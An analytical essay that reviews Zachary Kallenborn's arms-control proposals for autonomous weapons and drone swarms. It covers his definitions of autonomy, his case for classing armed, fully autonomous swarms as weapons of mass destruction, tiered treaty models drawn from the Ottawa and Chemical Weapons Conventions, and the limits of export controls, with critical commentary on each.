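# Zachary Kallenborn on arms control and verification for autonomous weapons

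## Kallenborn's question and the weapons it concerns

Zachary Kallenborn is an analyst of drone warfare, weapons of mass destruction and terrorism. Since 2020 he has written studies and essays on how states might control autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, lists him as a doctoral student in war studies at King's College London and as affiliated with the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, but have not yet agreed on rules for them.

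Much of that discussion is about whether to ban the weapons. Kallenborn asks a more practical question about which of the tools that states built for other weapons would work on a weapon defined by its software. The older tools depend on physical things. A state that enriches uranium needs cascades of centrifuges, which inspectors can look for, and chemical and biological weapons also take special materials, equipment and skills. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one from the outside. The autonomy may be only a setting. Hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

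Some researchers doubt that arms controllers should start by borrowing from existing regimes. Verbruggen (2021) argued in *Drone swarms*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that they will need new concepts because most arms-control treaties aim at individual weapons, whereas the harm of a swarm comes from what its members do collectively. Kallenborn's working assumption is that arms controllers can still borrow a good deal from the existing regimes.

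His main texts span five years. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force dated May 6, 2020, gives his basic definitions and his case for treating one kind of swarm as a weapon of mass destruction. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point condensed that case the same year and called for extending export controls to such swarms. *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm*, published in April 2021, brought the argument to the Bulletin's wider readership and stressed how easily swarm algorithms spread once written. Later that year, *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, turned from swarms to autonomous weapons in general, with the landmine and chemical weapons treaties as models. *A Plague on the Horizon* (2024), a brief for the Observer Research Foundation in India,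 covers why states want swarms, how they might get them and what could slow the spread. The 2025 Lawfare article covers what investigators can learn from a weapon after its use. It grew out of *Sherlock Drone*, a paper with Marcel Plichta in the RUSI Journal.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

In the Brookings essay, Kallenborn reduces autonomy to a sensor, a way to process what the sensor picks up, and a trigger that sets off the harmful payload. By that standard, autonomous weapons are old. During the American Civil War, Confederate forces laid the "Rains Patent", a sheet-iron landmine with a brass cap sealed in beeswax, which exploded when Union soldiers put enough pressure on it.

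His modern examples work the same way but have better sensors. The Phalanx is an American gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. South Korea has placed the SGR-A1, a gun turret that can reportedly be set to fire on its own, along the demilitarised zone with North Korea. Loitering munitions, which are something between a drone and a missile, hover over a battlefield and strike anything that matches a programmed description. One type homes in on radar signals.

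In Kallenborn's view, how dangerous such a weapon is to bystanders depends on what it senses, how it processes the signal and what kind of decision follows. A mine's pressure sensor needs only a threshold, which determines whether a tank or a child's hand will set it off. A munition that homes in on radar has a fairly distinctive signal to follow. Picking out soldiers in a camera image with machine learning is much harder, and fog, tree branches or an unfamiliar colour can cause errors. The three-part definition therefore covers far more weapons than anyone wants to ban. Its breadth helps counter the idea that autonomous weapons are science fiction, but it doesn't establish which of them need new rules.

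A weapon has a human in the loop when a person selects and engages the target. It has a human on the loop when the machine decides on targets while a person supervises and can override it. These labels depend on how well the supervision works. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a real difference.

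Recent weapons are even harder to label. In Operation Spiderweb, on June 1, 2025, Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airbases. People chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could complete the strike even if jamming cut its link to the operator, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. On Kallenborn's reading, a drone with this kind of terminal guidance can still have a human in the loop. Different code could take the human out of the loop on the same drone.

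In his 2020 work Kallenborn added a distinction that the loop vocabulary misses. He called a weapon fully autonomous only if it both chooses what to attack (self-targeting) and moves by itself (self-mobile). The SGR-A1 can choose targets but cannot move. Few civilians enter the demilitarised zone and the turret stays where the army put it, so the army can be fairly confident about who will come into the turret's sights. In Kallenborn's example, a self-targeting turret on the Antarctic sea ice threatens almost nobody, but if someone gives it wheels, it could move into a research station.

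Mobility matters because it takes away one of the commander's safeguards, the choice of where the weapon is used. Commanders can also lose that safeguard with weapons that don't move, since landmines kill civilians who walk onto them, often long after the soldiers have gone. Because Kallenborn required mobility, his definition of full autonomy was narrower than that of Human Rights Watch, which does not require movement and would include a fixed turret. By 2025 he was using the more common test himself, and described lethal autonomous weapons simply as those that select and engage targets without human input. Comparisons of his early and later proposals have to account for this change.

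Conversely, a system can be self-mobile without being self-targeting. Janes, the defence publisher, reported on a British test of an eight-vehicle swarm on April 28, 2026. In operation, artificial intelligence would control the swarm, while humans would decide on any lethal force.

### Swarms and drones en masse

Kallenborn defines a swarm more narrowly than news reports, which use the word for almost any large group of drones. He means several unmanned platforms or weapons that share an objective and adjust their behaviour autonomously as they communicate with one another. They can be miles apart and of different kinds, with some carrying sensors, some carrying weapons and some serving as decoys. He sets no minimum number, and his definition allows for a person approving every shot. The US Government Accountability Office's definition, which Sohail and Aatif (2025) cite in *The Regulation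 of Emerging Risks in Swarm Drone Technologies*, starts at three drones and includes minimal human oversight.

Drones en masse are many drones used together without that autonomous communication. People coordinate them, either live or through a program written beforehand. Kallenborn's example is a January 2018 attack on two Russian bases in Syria by 13 drones made of plywood and tape, with bombs strapped on. He concedes in an endnote that the thousand or so drones that formed the shape of a snowboarder over the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm either, because they followed a preset pattern and did not communicate with each other.

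The difference between a swarm and drones used en masse matters for defence and arms control. A defender can jam the links between the members of a swarm or exploit flaws in the algorithms that steer it, but neither method works against drones that do not communicate with each other. Drones en masse are also much easier to assemble because off-the-shelf models are enough, while making drones coordinate by themselves is technically difficult, especially for non-state groups. A rule that applied only to swarms would not cover mass attacks with uncoordinated drones, which are cheaper.

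Analysts disagree about how many true swarms exist. Verbruggen wrote in February 2021 that no army had used one in battle and that the formations in the news were remotely controlled or pre-programmed. Kallenborn dates the first combat use to May 2021, when Israel used a swarm to locate Hamas militants and relay the information for follow-up attacks. Swarms have since developed more slowly than the headlines suggest. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute in London, a Ukrainian specialist still calls the combat swarm "the holy grail".

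Kallenborn expects large swarms to need autonomy because people cannot keep up with them. Someone has to prevent collisions, monitor many sensor feeds, watch for enemy action and decide when to shoot, and each extra drone adds to the load. More operators would help, but their cost would cancel the savings that make cheap drones attractive, and a swarm of tens of thousands could not have one operator for each attack drone. Operators are already under strain with far fewer aircraft. Kallenborn cites a 2017 RAND Corporation study in which about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout. By 2024 he had dropped most of the hedging and wrote that swarms "must necessarily be autonomous" as they grow.

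That is too strong if it covers the choice of targets as well as movement. The Olympic drones show that a thousand aircraft can fly together with very little autonomy when nothing unexpected happens. Kallenborn acknowledges in the 2025 article that drones on pre-programmed GPS routes could produce an effect similar to a swarm's, and that arms controllers have shown little concern about autonomous navigation. Size is a strong reason to let drones steer themselves in a changing battle, but a weaker reason to let them choose their own targets, because a person might still approve a list of targets, or each strike, while software handles the flying, as in the British test. Kallenborn does show that approval becomes harder to do properly as the number of armed drones rises, since the operator must take in more information in less time.

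The weapon that worries him most is what he calls the armed, fully autonomous drone swarm, or AFADS, which carries weapons, moves by itself and selects its own targets. It is the only type of swarm he classes as a weapon of mass destruction. A swarm with one armed drone among many unarmed ones would technically meet the definition, so the term needs a threshold of size or firepower before a treaty could use it.

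### Two fears

Kallenborn sees two fears behind every arms-control debate. Supporters of a treaty fear what a weapon will do if it spreads, while opponents fear lacking a weapon that their enemies have.

The first fear about autonomous weapons is that a machine will mistake a civilian for a soldier. People fear this because machine learning is brittle, and because mistakes will become more frequent if states field many more of these weapons and some states test them badly. When Kallenborn wrote the essay in 2021, the leading case was an uncertain report about a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Later reports are more definite. A Russian Molniya drone chose its own target on July 6, 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

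The second fear is mainly about speed. A person typically needs about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. An active defence system from the German company Rheinmetall can react to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond. General John Murray, then the head of US Army Futures Command, doubted that any human could keep up with a lethal swarm. A state that had given up fast autonomous defences might be unable to defend against one.

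Militaries have other reasons to want autonomous weapons. A weapon that needs no orders has no radio link for an enemy to jam and no operator for an enemy to kill. It also eases the shortage of trained crews. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, which argues for a ban, acknowledges that doing without the link removes both a weak point and a delay. Many officers also reject the first fear, arguing that tired, frustrated or overconfident people make mistakes that machines would not.

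The comparison of milliseconds is of limited use, however, because both figures describe a reaction to a stimulus, which in Rheinmetall's case is a grenade in flight. Deciding whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or a wounded fighter who has stopped fighting is a different kind of task. In 2020 Kallenborn noted that building such analysis into a swarm could slow it down and give the enemy an opening. The advantage in speed is clearest where the task requires the least judgment. Fast warfare also does not always exclude people. In *Ukraine's Drone War* (2026), Kasapoğlu describes a war fought at machine speed and includes human command among the factors that together produce that speed.

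Full autonomy also creates risks for the army that adopts it. A coding error or a cyberattack could turn a swarm on friendly troops, and a swarm that strayed over a border could bring another country into the war. Kallenborn concluded in 2020 that the incentives were mixed, but that such swarms could plausibly emerge because a state or its military might still judge the benefits worth the risks. Governments with large arsenals have not ruled them out since. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at an international summit on military AI in Spain early in 2026. The second fear would explain the refusal, though other motives could too.

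Kallenborn argues that states should assess each type of autonomous weapon by its military value and its risk to civilians, and begin arms control with those that are high in risk and low in value. An anti-missile gun at sea would rank very differently from a drone that hunts people in a town. Weapons that are high in both risk and value are the difficult cases, and the ranking doesn't resolve how to handle them.

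His proposals for acting on such a ranking draw on five kinds of tool. Classification puts a weapon into an existing category, such as weapons of mass destruction, so that the treaties and policies for that category apply to it. Treaty limits forbid or restrict some weapons but not others, as the Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines but permits anti-vehicle ones. Export controls are national licensing rules on the transfer of weapons, components, software or know-how abroad. Confidence-building measures are steps, often voluntary, that states take to show one another what they are doing, such as sharing methods for operating autonomous weapons safely. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Kallenborn warned in the Modern War Institute article that verification would be very difficult for autonomous weapons because full autonomy exists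 mainly in code.

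## Classifying some drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn's earliest proposal was to treat armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). If governments accepted the label, some existing treaties and agencies might cover these swarms without years of new negotiation. But governments have never agreed on a definition of WMD. In the 2020 Air Force study, Kallenborn relied on a review by Seth Carus, who found 20 definitions within the US government alone.

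### The trouble with the definitions

Some of these definitions list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and sometimes radiological weapons or high explosives. A list is easy to apply, but it gives no reason for grouping these weapons together, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to add a new one. Other definitions include any weapon that kills large numbers of people or causes massive destruction. Kallenborn thinks these are too broad, since they cover large conventional bombs and the airliners used in the September 11, 2001 attacks.

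Carus preferred a UN definition that covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". The wording comes from the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments in 1948, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979). The study mistakenly attributes it to the General Assembly in 1946, and Kallenborn (2020) repeats that year in *In Defense of 'WMD'*. The mistake doesn't affect Kallenborn's argument, and if anything the definition supports it, since the drafters clearly expected new kinds of WMD.

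Kallenborn rejects it anyway, because chemical and biological weapons vary so much in their effects. An assassin killed Georgi Markov with a single pellet of ricin, and if a weapon only has to match that, a handgun would count as a WMD. This reading is uncharitable, because the natural comparison is with what chemical weapons can do on a large scale. Kallenborn makes the same allowance for swarms when he says that a swarm with one small gun doesn't count against his case, because almost any WMD can come in trivial sizes.

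### Three tests

Kallenborn finds three reasons why people separate WMD from other weapons: how much harm the weapons do, whether their users can spare civilians, and how they cause injury.

| | Degree of harm | Ability to spare civilians | Method of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | High: about 90,000 deaths in the First World War | Poor: wind can carry the agent | Distinct: asphyxiation, nerve disruption, burns |
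| Biological weapons | Potentially very high | Poor: agents drift and some diseases spread | Distinct: disease |
| Drone swarms in general | Potentially high, depending on size and weapons | Similar to other long-range weapons if people choose the targets | Conventional: bullets and explosions |
| AFADS | Potentially high, depending on size and weapons | Poor with the technology of 2020 | Conventional: bullets and explosions |

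Kallenborn argues that a swarm can grow large enough to exceed any threshold of harm a government might set. Ten thousand drones with large bombs and missiles would surely cause mass casualties, but so would enough artillery, which nobody calls a WMD. The argument therefore works only if a swarm counts as one weapon. His definition gives a reason to count it that way, since the drones share information and an objective. His evidence that swarms can grow is weaker. It includes a Chinese record of 3,051 drones in the air at once, but those were pre-programmed, which by his own definition makes them drones en masse rather than a swarm. The study identifies coordination as the main limit on swarm size, and a pre-programmed display doesn't test that limit.

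The second test comes from the law of war, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to limit civilian losses. Kallenborn argues that WMD make this impossible because gas drifts, diseases spread and nuclear blasts are so large. In his view, a swarm raises no new moral problem if people select its targets, but an AFADS does because its software must tell a rifle from a rake and then decide whether the person holding the rifle is a lawful target. He judged in 2020 that software could do this only for specific, predefined targets.

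The Modern War Institute article calls such swarms "inherently" unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers, while the study limits the main claim to the near term. The difference matters because better software could make an AFADS better at telling them apart, and by Kallenborn's reasoning it might then cease to be a WMD, whereas no software update will stop nerve gas from drifting. Whether a swarm counts as a WMD also depends on where a commander sends it. Kallenborn accepts that warships on the open ocean are easier to recognise than soldiers in a town, and that a swarm restricted to attacking other drones would be less dangerous to people. A treaty on such swarms would be hard to write because a change of software or location could take a weapon out of the category.

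AFADS fail the third test. Because WMD injure people in unusual ways, governments have developed unusual defences against them, such as respirators, vaccines and radiation detectors. The American BioWatch programme samples the air for biological agents. Such a detector would not detect a swarm with ordinary weapons, and gas masks would not protect people from bullets. Much of what governments know about protecting people from WMD would therefore be useless against the swarm. It would also leave no contamination to clean up.

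Kallenborn doesn't say how many of the three tests a weapon has to pass. By his own account, radiological weapons fail the harm test, yet many official lists of weapons of mass destruction include them. Passing two may be enough, but whether AFADS qualify is then a judgment about how closely they resemble the weapons already accepted as such. In *Swarming Drones*, a later handbook chapter, he calls drone swarms in general new weapons of mass destruction, which goes further than his tests allow.

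### How much harm, and how many mistakes

In the 2021 Bulletin essay, Kallenborn wrote that a swarm would need only 39,000 armed drones to reach Nagasaki's level of potential harm. That number is the low end of the death toll in his 2020 study, 39,000 to 80,000, so the calculation assumes that every drone reaches a target and kills one person. He noted that fewer drones might be enough if each could harm several people.

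Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who supports the WMD label, reports that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets. At that rate, and still assuming one death for each drone that arrives, matching the low estimate of deaths at Nagasaki would take 156,000 drones. The loss rate in an undefended city would probably be much lower. The comparison shows only that enough drones could kill that many people, not that anyone could coordinate them. The American test that opens Kallenborn's essay involved 103 drones. Elsewhere he is more cautious and places swarms alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps low-yield nuclear weapons.

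His other calculation concerns mistakes. He supposes, as an illustration, that a well-tested autonomous weapon hits the wrong target 0.1 percent of the time. In 1,000 independent engagements, the expected number of wrong hits is 1,000 × 0.001, or one. The chance of no wrong hits is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. In 39,000 engagements, the expected number is 39, and at least one is practically certain.

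Those mistakes could each kill someone, but they don't make the weapon indiscriminate. If 999 of every 1,000 strikes hit the intended military target, the attack would be very precise. The arithmetic supports the comparison with chemical weapons only if the true error rate is far higher or if many errors happen at once.

Kallenborn notes that one drone may mistake civilian vehicles for military transports and signal to the others that they are acceptable targets, so errors may spread through a swarm. In an extreme case, each of 1,000 drones has a 0.1 percent chance of starting such an error, and all the others always follow. The chance that at least one drone starts an error is about 63 percent, the same as if the drones erred independently, but all 1,000 strikes then go wrong. The expected number of wrong strikes is about 632, compared with one if the errors were independent.

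A better design might require several drones to agree before any of them fires. This helps if they make mistakes for different reasons, but drones running the same software in the same fog will tend to make the same mistake. Drones en masse, which don't communicate with each other, could share this weakness if each selected its own targets. Kallenborn also describes a risk specific to swarms that he calls "emergent error", in which inaccurate information from many drones combines into a collective mistake.

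### What the label would change

Two treaties ban WMD from particular places without defining the term, and Kallenborn argues that both would apply to AFADS if AFADS are WMD. The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) forbids its parties to place WMD, or installations specifically designed to store, test or use them, on or under the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. A swarm waiting for orders on the deep seabed could break this rule, but one moving through the water above would not. Kallenborn suggests in the Modern War Institute article that applying the treaties might reduce the danger swarms pose to nuclear forces at sea. The benefit would be small if the swarm never had to rest on the seabed.

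The other is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The 2020 study describes it as a ban on WMD on the moon and other celestial bodies, which is too narrow. Article IV also bans placing them in orbit or stationing them in space in any other manner. Classifying some drone swarms as WMD would add little on celestial bodies, because Article IV already prohibits military bases and the testing of any weapon there. The classification would matter most in orbit, where the ban covers only nuclear weapons and other WMD.

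Both treaties depend on what their parties take "weapons of mass destruction" to mean. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the term is commonly understood to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Kallenborn wants the United States to declare that AFADS count too, but that wouldn't bind Russia or China. He recognises that states might abandon a treaty to keep their swarms, but argues that they should accept the limits because losing the treaty could put nuclear weapons in space. That danger is also a reason for caution about extending a working treaty to cover a disputed weapon.

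Kallenborn argues more broadly that arms control has worked unusually well for WMD. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whereas China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty. But those WMD treaties cover only the weapons they name, so calling an AFADS a WMD would not bring it under any of them. Most of the protection Kallenborn has in mind would still need a new agreement.

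Governments could act on the label more easily at home. In the US, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency prepares the military for WMD, and an office in the Department of Homeland Security works to detect them inside the country. Kallenborn suggests that each organization of this kind should consider why it treats WMD separately. One that develops protective gear would have little to offer against swarms, for the same reason they fail his third test, but one that tries to prevent mass-casualty terrorism would have good reason to include them.

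The label might also affect decisions to go to war. Kallenborn cites a December 2012 Washington Post and ABC News poll that found only 17 percent of Americans thought the US military should get involved in Syria's civil war. Support rose to 63 percent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people, and to 70 percent if it lost control of them. ABC News' *Few Back U.S. Military Role in Syria* (2012) also reported the 63 percent figure.

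Those answers were hypothetical, and opinion was different when a real case arose. In September 2013, when President Obama was considering air strikes over a chemical attack, 32 percent of Americans favoured them and 58 percent were opposed, according to figures collected by Polling Report. Langer Research, reporting on another poll then, described "a re-thinking" of the view from December. In April 2017, after President Trump had ordered a strike, 56 percent were in favour. The use of chemical weapons may well make the public more willing to intervene, but the 2012 poll is not a reliable measure of how much.

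Kallenborn also uses the poll to answer critics who say the term WMD helped build support for the Iraq War. They argue that the term makes people fear chemical and biological weapons more by associating them with nuclear ones. He replies that the pollsters asked specifically about chemical weapons and opinion still changed. That reply weakens his own proposal, because if people react to chemical weapons whatever they are called, there is less reason to think they would react to a drone swarm because a government called it a WMD.

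Kallenborn doesn't want intervention to be automatic. He writes that an attack on civilians by 10,000 drones might merit it, but a two-drone attack on a military base during a war probably should not. He also wants governments to consider sanctions and other responses short of force.

### The swarm score

Governments would need some way to decide when a swarm becomes a WMD, somewhere between two drones and 10,000. Kallenborn proposes a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions. His model is the firepower score used in war games, which combines a weapon's lethality with its rate of fire. He uses 1,000 drones, each carrying a hand grenade's worth of explosive, as a rough baseline until someone does the modelling.

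The score deliberately leaves out the target's defences so that governments can compare one swarm with another. It also ignores unarmed drones, although Kallenborn stresses elsewhere that scouts and decoys make the armed ones more effective. More seriously, it omits autonomy. A swarm whose operators approve every shot could score as high as one that chooses its own targets, yet on his account only the autonomous swarm can be a WMD. Governments could use the score for his first test but would need a separate measure for the second.

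Any fixed number also invites evasion. Kallenborn concedes that a limit of 1,000 drones might lead to a swarm of 999, but thinks this would still be better than facing 10,000. That is reasonable if swarms stay the same size after launch, but he also expects commanders to add and remove drones as a mission requires, and two swarms of 999 might combine in the air.

### Objections and later evidence

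Critics of the term WMD object that it groups very different weapons together. The Arms Control Association's *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'* calls it misleading to include chemical weapons, which are far less lethal by weight than nuclear ones. Kallenborn answers that the alternatives have the same fault. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons" is also a list of unlike things, with no principle for deciding what to add. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that WMD is a good category. The Arms Control Association's own suggestion for chemical weapons, "weapons of indiscriminate destruction", would suit an AFADS better, because Kallenborn's case depends heavily on the danger to civilians.

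The same article also distinguishes kinds of weapon by whether defence against them is feasible, and by that measure drones look more conventional. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market by the end of 2019, and adds that nets and small arms may stop some drones. He concludes in the study that swarms would be less reliable deterrents than nuclear weapons. But civilians have almost no counter-drone equipment. Choussat argues that defences would struggle to cover a whole city, and that jamming will matter less as drones stop depending on radio links. However, Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) write in *Swarming Terror* that mass casualties are at the high end of what terrorists with several drones might achieve, and that such groups face considerable challenges.

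Better software would undermine the classification more directly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines may eventually distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do, because they don't panic, can combine more information and can hold their fire, being expendable. Another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, expected in 2012 that machines might manage some limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years. Kallenborn replies to Arkin that freedom from emotion is an advantage only once a machine has near-human judgment, and that armies won't be careless with expensive robots. He still accepts that technology may reduce the problem. His claim was about the near term, while Arkin and Sharkey disagree mainly about the distant future.

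Six years later, that narrower claim has some support. Choussat writes that humans are still needed to tell enemies from friends on a battlefield, particularly when soldiers are camouflaged. The July 2026 strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is consistent with this, but one strike can't establish an error rate, and Choussat's essay is an argument for action rather than a test of targeting systems. Kallenborn also suggested that reliable discrimination might need near-human artificial intelligence, which he thought unlikely soon "if ever". AI has since improved much faster than he expected, although a cheap drone can't carry the computers that run the most capable models.

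On Choussat's view, a swarm could be a WMD because of what its owner intends, however well it can recognise a target. An attacker who wants to kill civilians doesn't need to tell them from soldiers, so a weapon for that purpose requires less sophisticated software than one for the battlefield. Choussat also thinks rogue states might value swarms as a deterrent because swarms are easier to control than a disease. Better recognition would worsen the kind of attack Kallenborn warned about in 2020, in which governments use swarms for genocide, with software that picks out people by visible signs of ethnicity.

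## Treaty limits, export controls and confidence-building measures

Classifying AFADS as weapons of mass destruction would trigger few existing rules, so states that want limits would mostly have to write new ones. They would first have to agree on which weapons to cover. In his 2021 Brookings essay, Kallenborn reported that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to ban all autonomous weapons, while the International Committee of the Red Cross focused on "unpredictable" ones. The great military powers argued that existing international law was enough.

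Kallenborn argued for a middle position in his October 2020 Foreign Policy essay, *A Partial Ban on Autonomous Weapons Would Make Everyone Safer*. His rule of starting with weapons that are high in risk and low in military value still needs a way to decide which weapons it covers, and the Brookings essay offers two treaties as models.

### Which weapons to restrict

Kallenborn's first model for a treaty is the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which exempts anti-vehicle mines. He suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise cover only anti-personnel weapons that use machine learning, because software has trouble telling farmers from soldiers. Military powers could then keep the weapons they fear giving up, and might find the treaty easier to accept.

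The Ottawa Convention's record gives this hope limited support. More than 160 states joined, but China, Russia and the United States did not, even though the treaty would have let them keep their anti-vehicle mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since reassessed the value of the banned mines, and all gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Kallenborn's rule depends on estimates of military value, which can change quickly when a state feels threatened.

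The rule may not cover the weapon he wants to restrict. A drone that uses machine learning to find soldiers puts civilians at high risk, but an army that is short of infantry and faces heavy jamming might value it highly.

The proposed treaty would also miss some of the mistakes that worry him. In his 2024 example, a swarm hunting tanks attacks a school bus by mistake, and a ban on anti-personnel weapons wouldn't cover that case. The distinction between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle weapons is also less firm for drones than for mines. A person's weight normally won't set off an anti-vehicle mine, but a drone that recognises trucks might need only new software to recognise people.

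The second model is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which sorts chemicals by their history as weapons and their civilian uses into three schedules, each with different restrictions. Sarin is in Schedule 1 because it has almost no peaceful use. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but the plastics industry uses it in bulk, so it is in Schedule 3.

Kallenborn would sort autonomous weapons by how likely they are to make a mistake and how much a mistake would harm civilians. A turret that defends a ship against missiles would be in the lowest tier, and an offensive weapon that uses machine learning to target people would be in a higher one. Autonomous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would be at the top, and he says nobody should ever use them.

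The top tier is the easiest to defend, but much of it repeats existing law, since treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, autonomous or otherwise. The rule would add more for nuclear weapons, where the major powers have shown some willingness to agree. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The other tiers are harder to apply to autonomous weapons. The schedules list substances, and sarin is the same molecule wherever it is made, but no comparable list exists for autonomy. As with the WMD label, a change of software or location could move a weapon out of its category. The owner of a weapon that attacks only radars could update it to attack people, then undo the change before anyone inspected the weapon. The US Army has used a land version of the Phalanx to protect bases from rockets, and civilians may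 be much closer to those bases than they are to ships at sea.

States would struggle to keep such a list up to date. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, CWC members took 20 months to agree to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1. A drone maker can change its targeting software much faster than that.

Kallenborn's comparison leaves out the CWC's purpose-based ban, which may be the part of the treaty that best suits autonomous weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone means to use as a weapon, while the schedules mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Chlorine is on no schedule, for example, yet gassing people with it is illegal. States could likewise prohibit a use, such as letting software choose people as targets, whatever the hardware. They could then use tiers only to decide how much to disclose about each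 type of weapon. The prohibition wouldn't need revising whenever the software changed, though someone would still have to establish how a weapon had been used.

The United States already applies roughly tiered rules to its own forces. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt from this review, as long as they target objects rather than people.

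The directive draws a line close to the one Kallenborn suggests, but it requires a review where he would consider a ban. The terms remain in dispute even within one country. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions and warns that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Slowing the spread

Even with a treaty, governments would still have to keep restricted weapons from terrorists and from states outside the treaty. In the 2024 brief, Kallenborn divides a drone swarm into four parts that a military has to acquire, some of which are much better suited to export controls than others.

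| Part of the swarm | What it includes | How well export controls fit |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Anything from a quadcopter to a large Reaper drone or a naval vessel | Well for large military drones, badly for hobby models |
| Payload | Sensors, bombs, guns, jammers, possibly chemical or biological agents | Well for munitions, less well for ordinary cameras |
| Control station | A handheld device, a truck, an aircraft or a base | Well for military systems, badly for commercial devices |
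| Swarm management system | Algorithms, software and any special hardware that connects the drones | Badly for anything that people can copy or remember |

By 2020, 38 states had armed drones and another 28 had programmes to develop them. To build a swarm, most of them would still need the software, which someone could carry on a thumb drive, or the know-how to write it. Kallenborn accepts that governments would find it hard to detect the transfer of either.

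Kallenborn expects established defence companies to obey the rules, since few would risk their relationship with a government over one sale. Start-ups worry him more. They may not know that the rules apply to them, and they may lack the staff to check their customers or the security to keep out hackers. University researchers may not recognise the military uses of their work, and some collaborate with colleagues in countries of concern. He cites press reports from June 2023 that Iran had worked with British scientists on lasers that could link the drones in a swarm. He wants governments to work with companies and universities because governments would otherwise miss many illicit transfers.

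Basic swarming algorithms already appear in open research, which American export rules generally don't restrict, and engineering students at MIT designed the Perdix drones that the US military launched in its 103-drone test. States can also get around export controls by stealing designs or recovering downed drones. Iran captured an American RQ-170 in December 2011 and then built its own version.

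A military swarm requires more than software, however. Kallenborn's commercial example, Red Cat's 4-Ship, manages four working drones and two in reserve. They are unarmed, and a military buyer would probably have to modify or replace the software to release weapons and cope with jamming. An army also has to transport its drones and replace those it loses. Ukraine was losing an estimated 10,000 a month in 2023. Export controls therefore have a better chance of delaying large military swarms than small improvised ones.

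The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 states, sets limits for individual aircraft, which are badly suited to swarms. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. A thousand drones carrying 5 kilograms each could together deliver 5,000 kilograms, ten times the payload threshold, though each drone would be far below it. A looser category covers drones with smaller payloads that can fly 300 kilometres, but many battlefield drones can't fly that far.

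Kallenborn wrote in 2024 that the regime would apply to swarms of aerial drones that carry more than 500 kilograms. The United States had already relaxed its interpretation in July 2020, when it began treating large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour as if they were in the looser category. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft. These changes made it easier to sell drones above the 500-kilogram threshold.

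Controls on components have also let many parts through. Kallenborn cites a January 2023 CNN report that 40 parts in one Iranian Shahed-136, about three-quarters of those identified, came from Western manufacturers despite years of sanctions. The drone shows that a sanctioned state could still get the parts, but a single example can't show how common this is or how much the sanctions raised Iran's costs.

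Chemical weapons are easier to control than swarm software because making them takes bulk ingredients. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate their chemical and biological export licensing, lists precursors such as thiodiglycol, which is used in ink but can also be made into mustard gas. A state that wants a stockpile has to buy such chemicals by the tonne, and a supplier may notice. Pathogens are more like swarm software because a thief could grow a large stock from a tiny sample. The thief would still need to keep the sample alive, grow it and disperse it, and the Australia Group also lists fermenters and other equipment for that work. Copying software takes only a computer, so controls on swarms would have to focus on the armed drones that run it.

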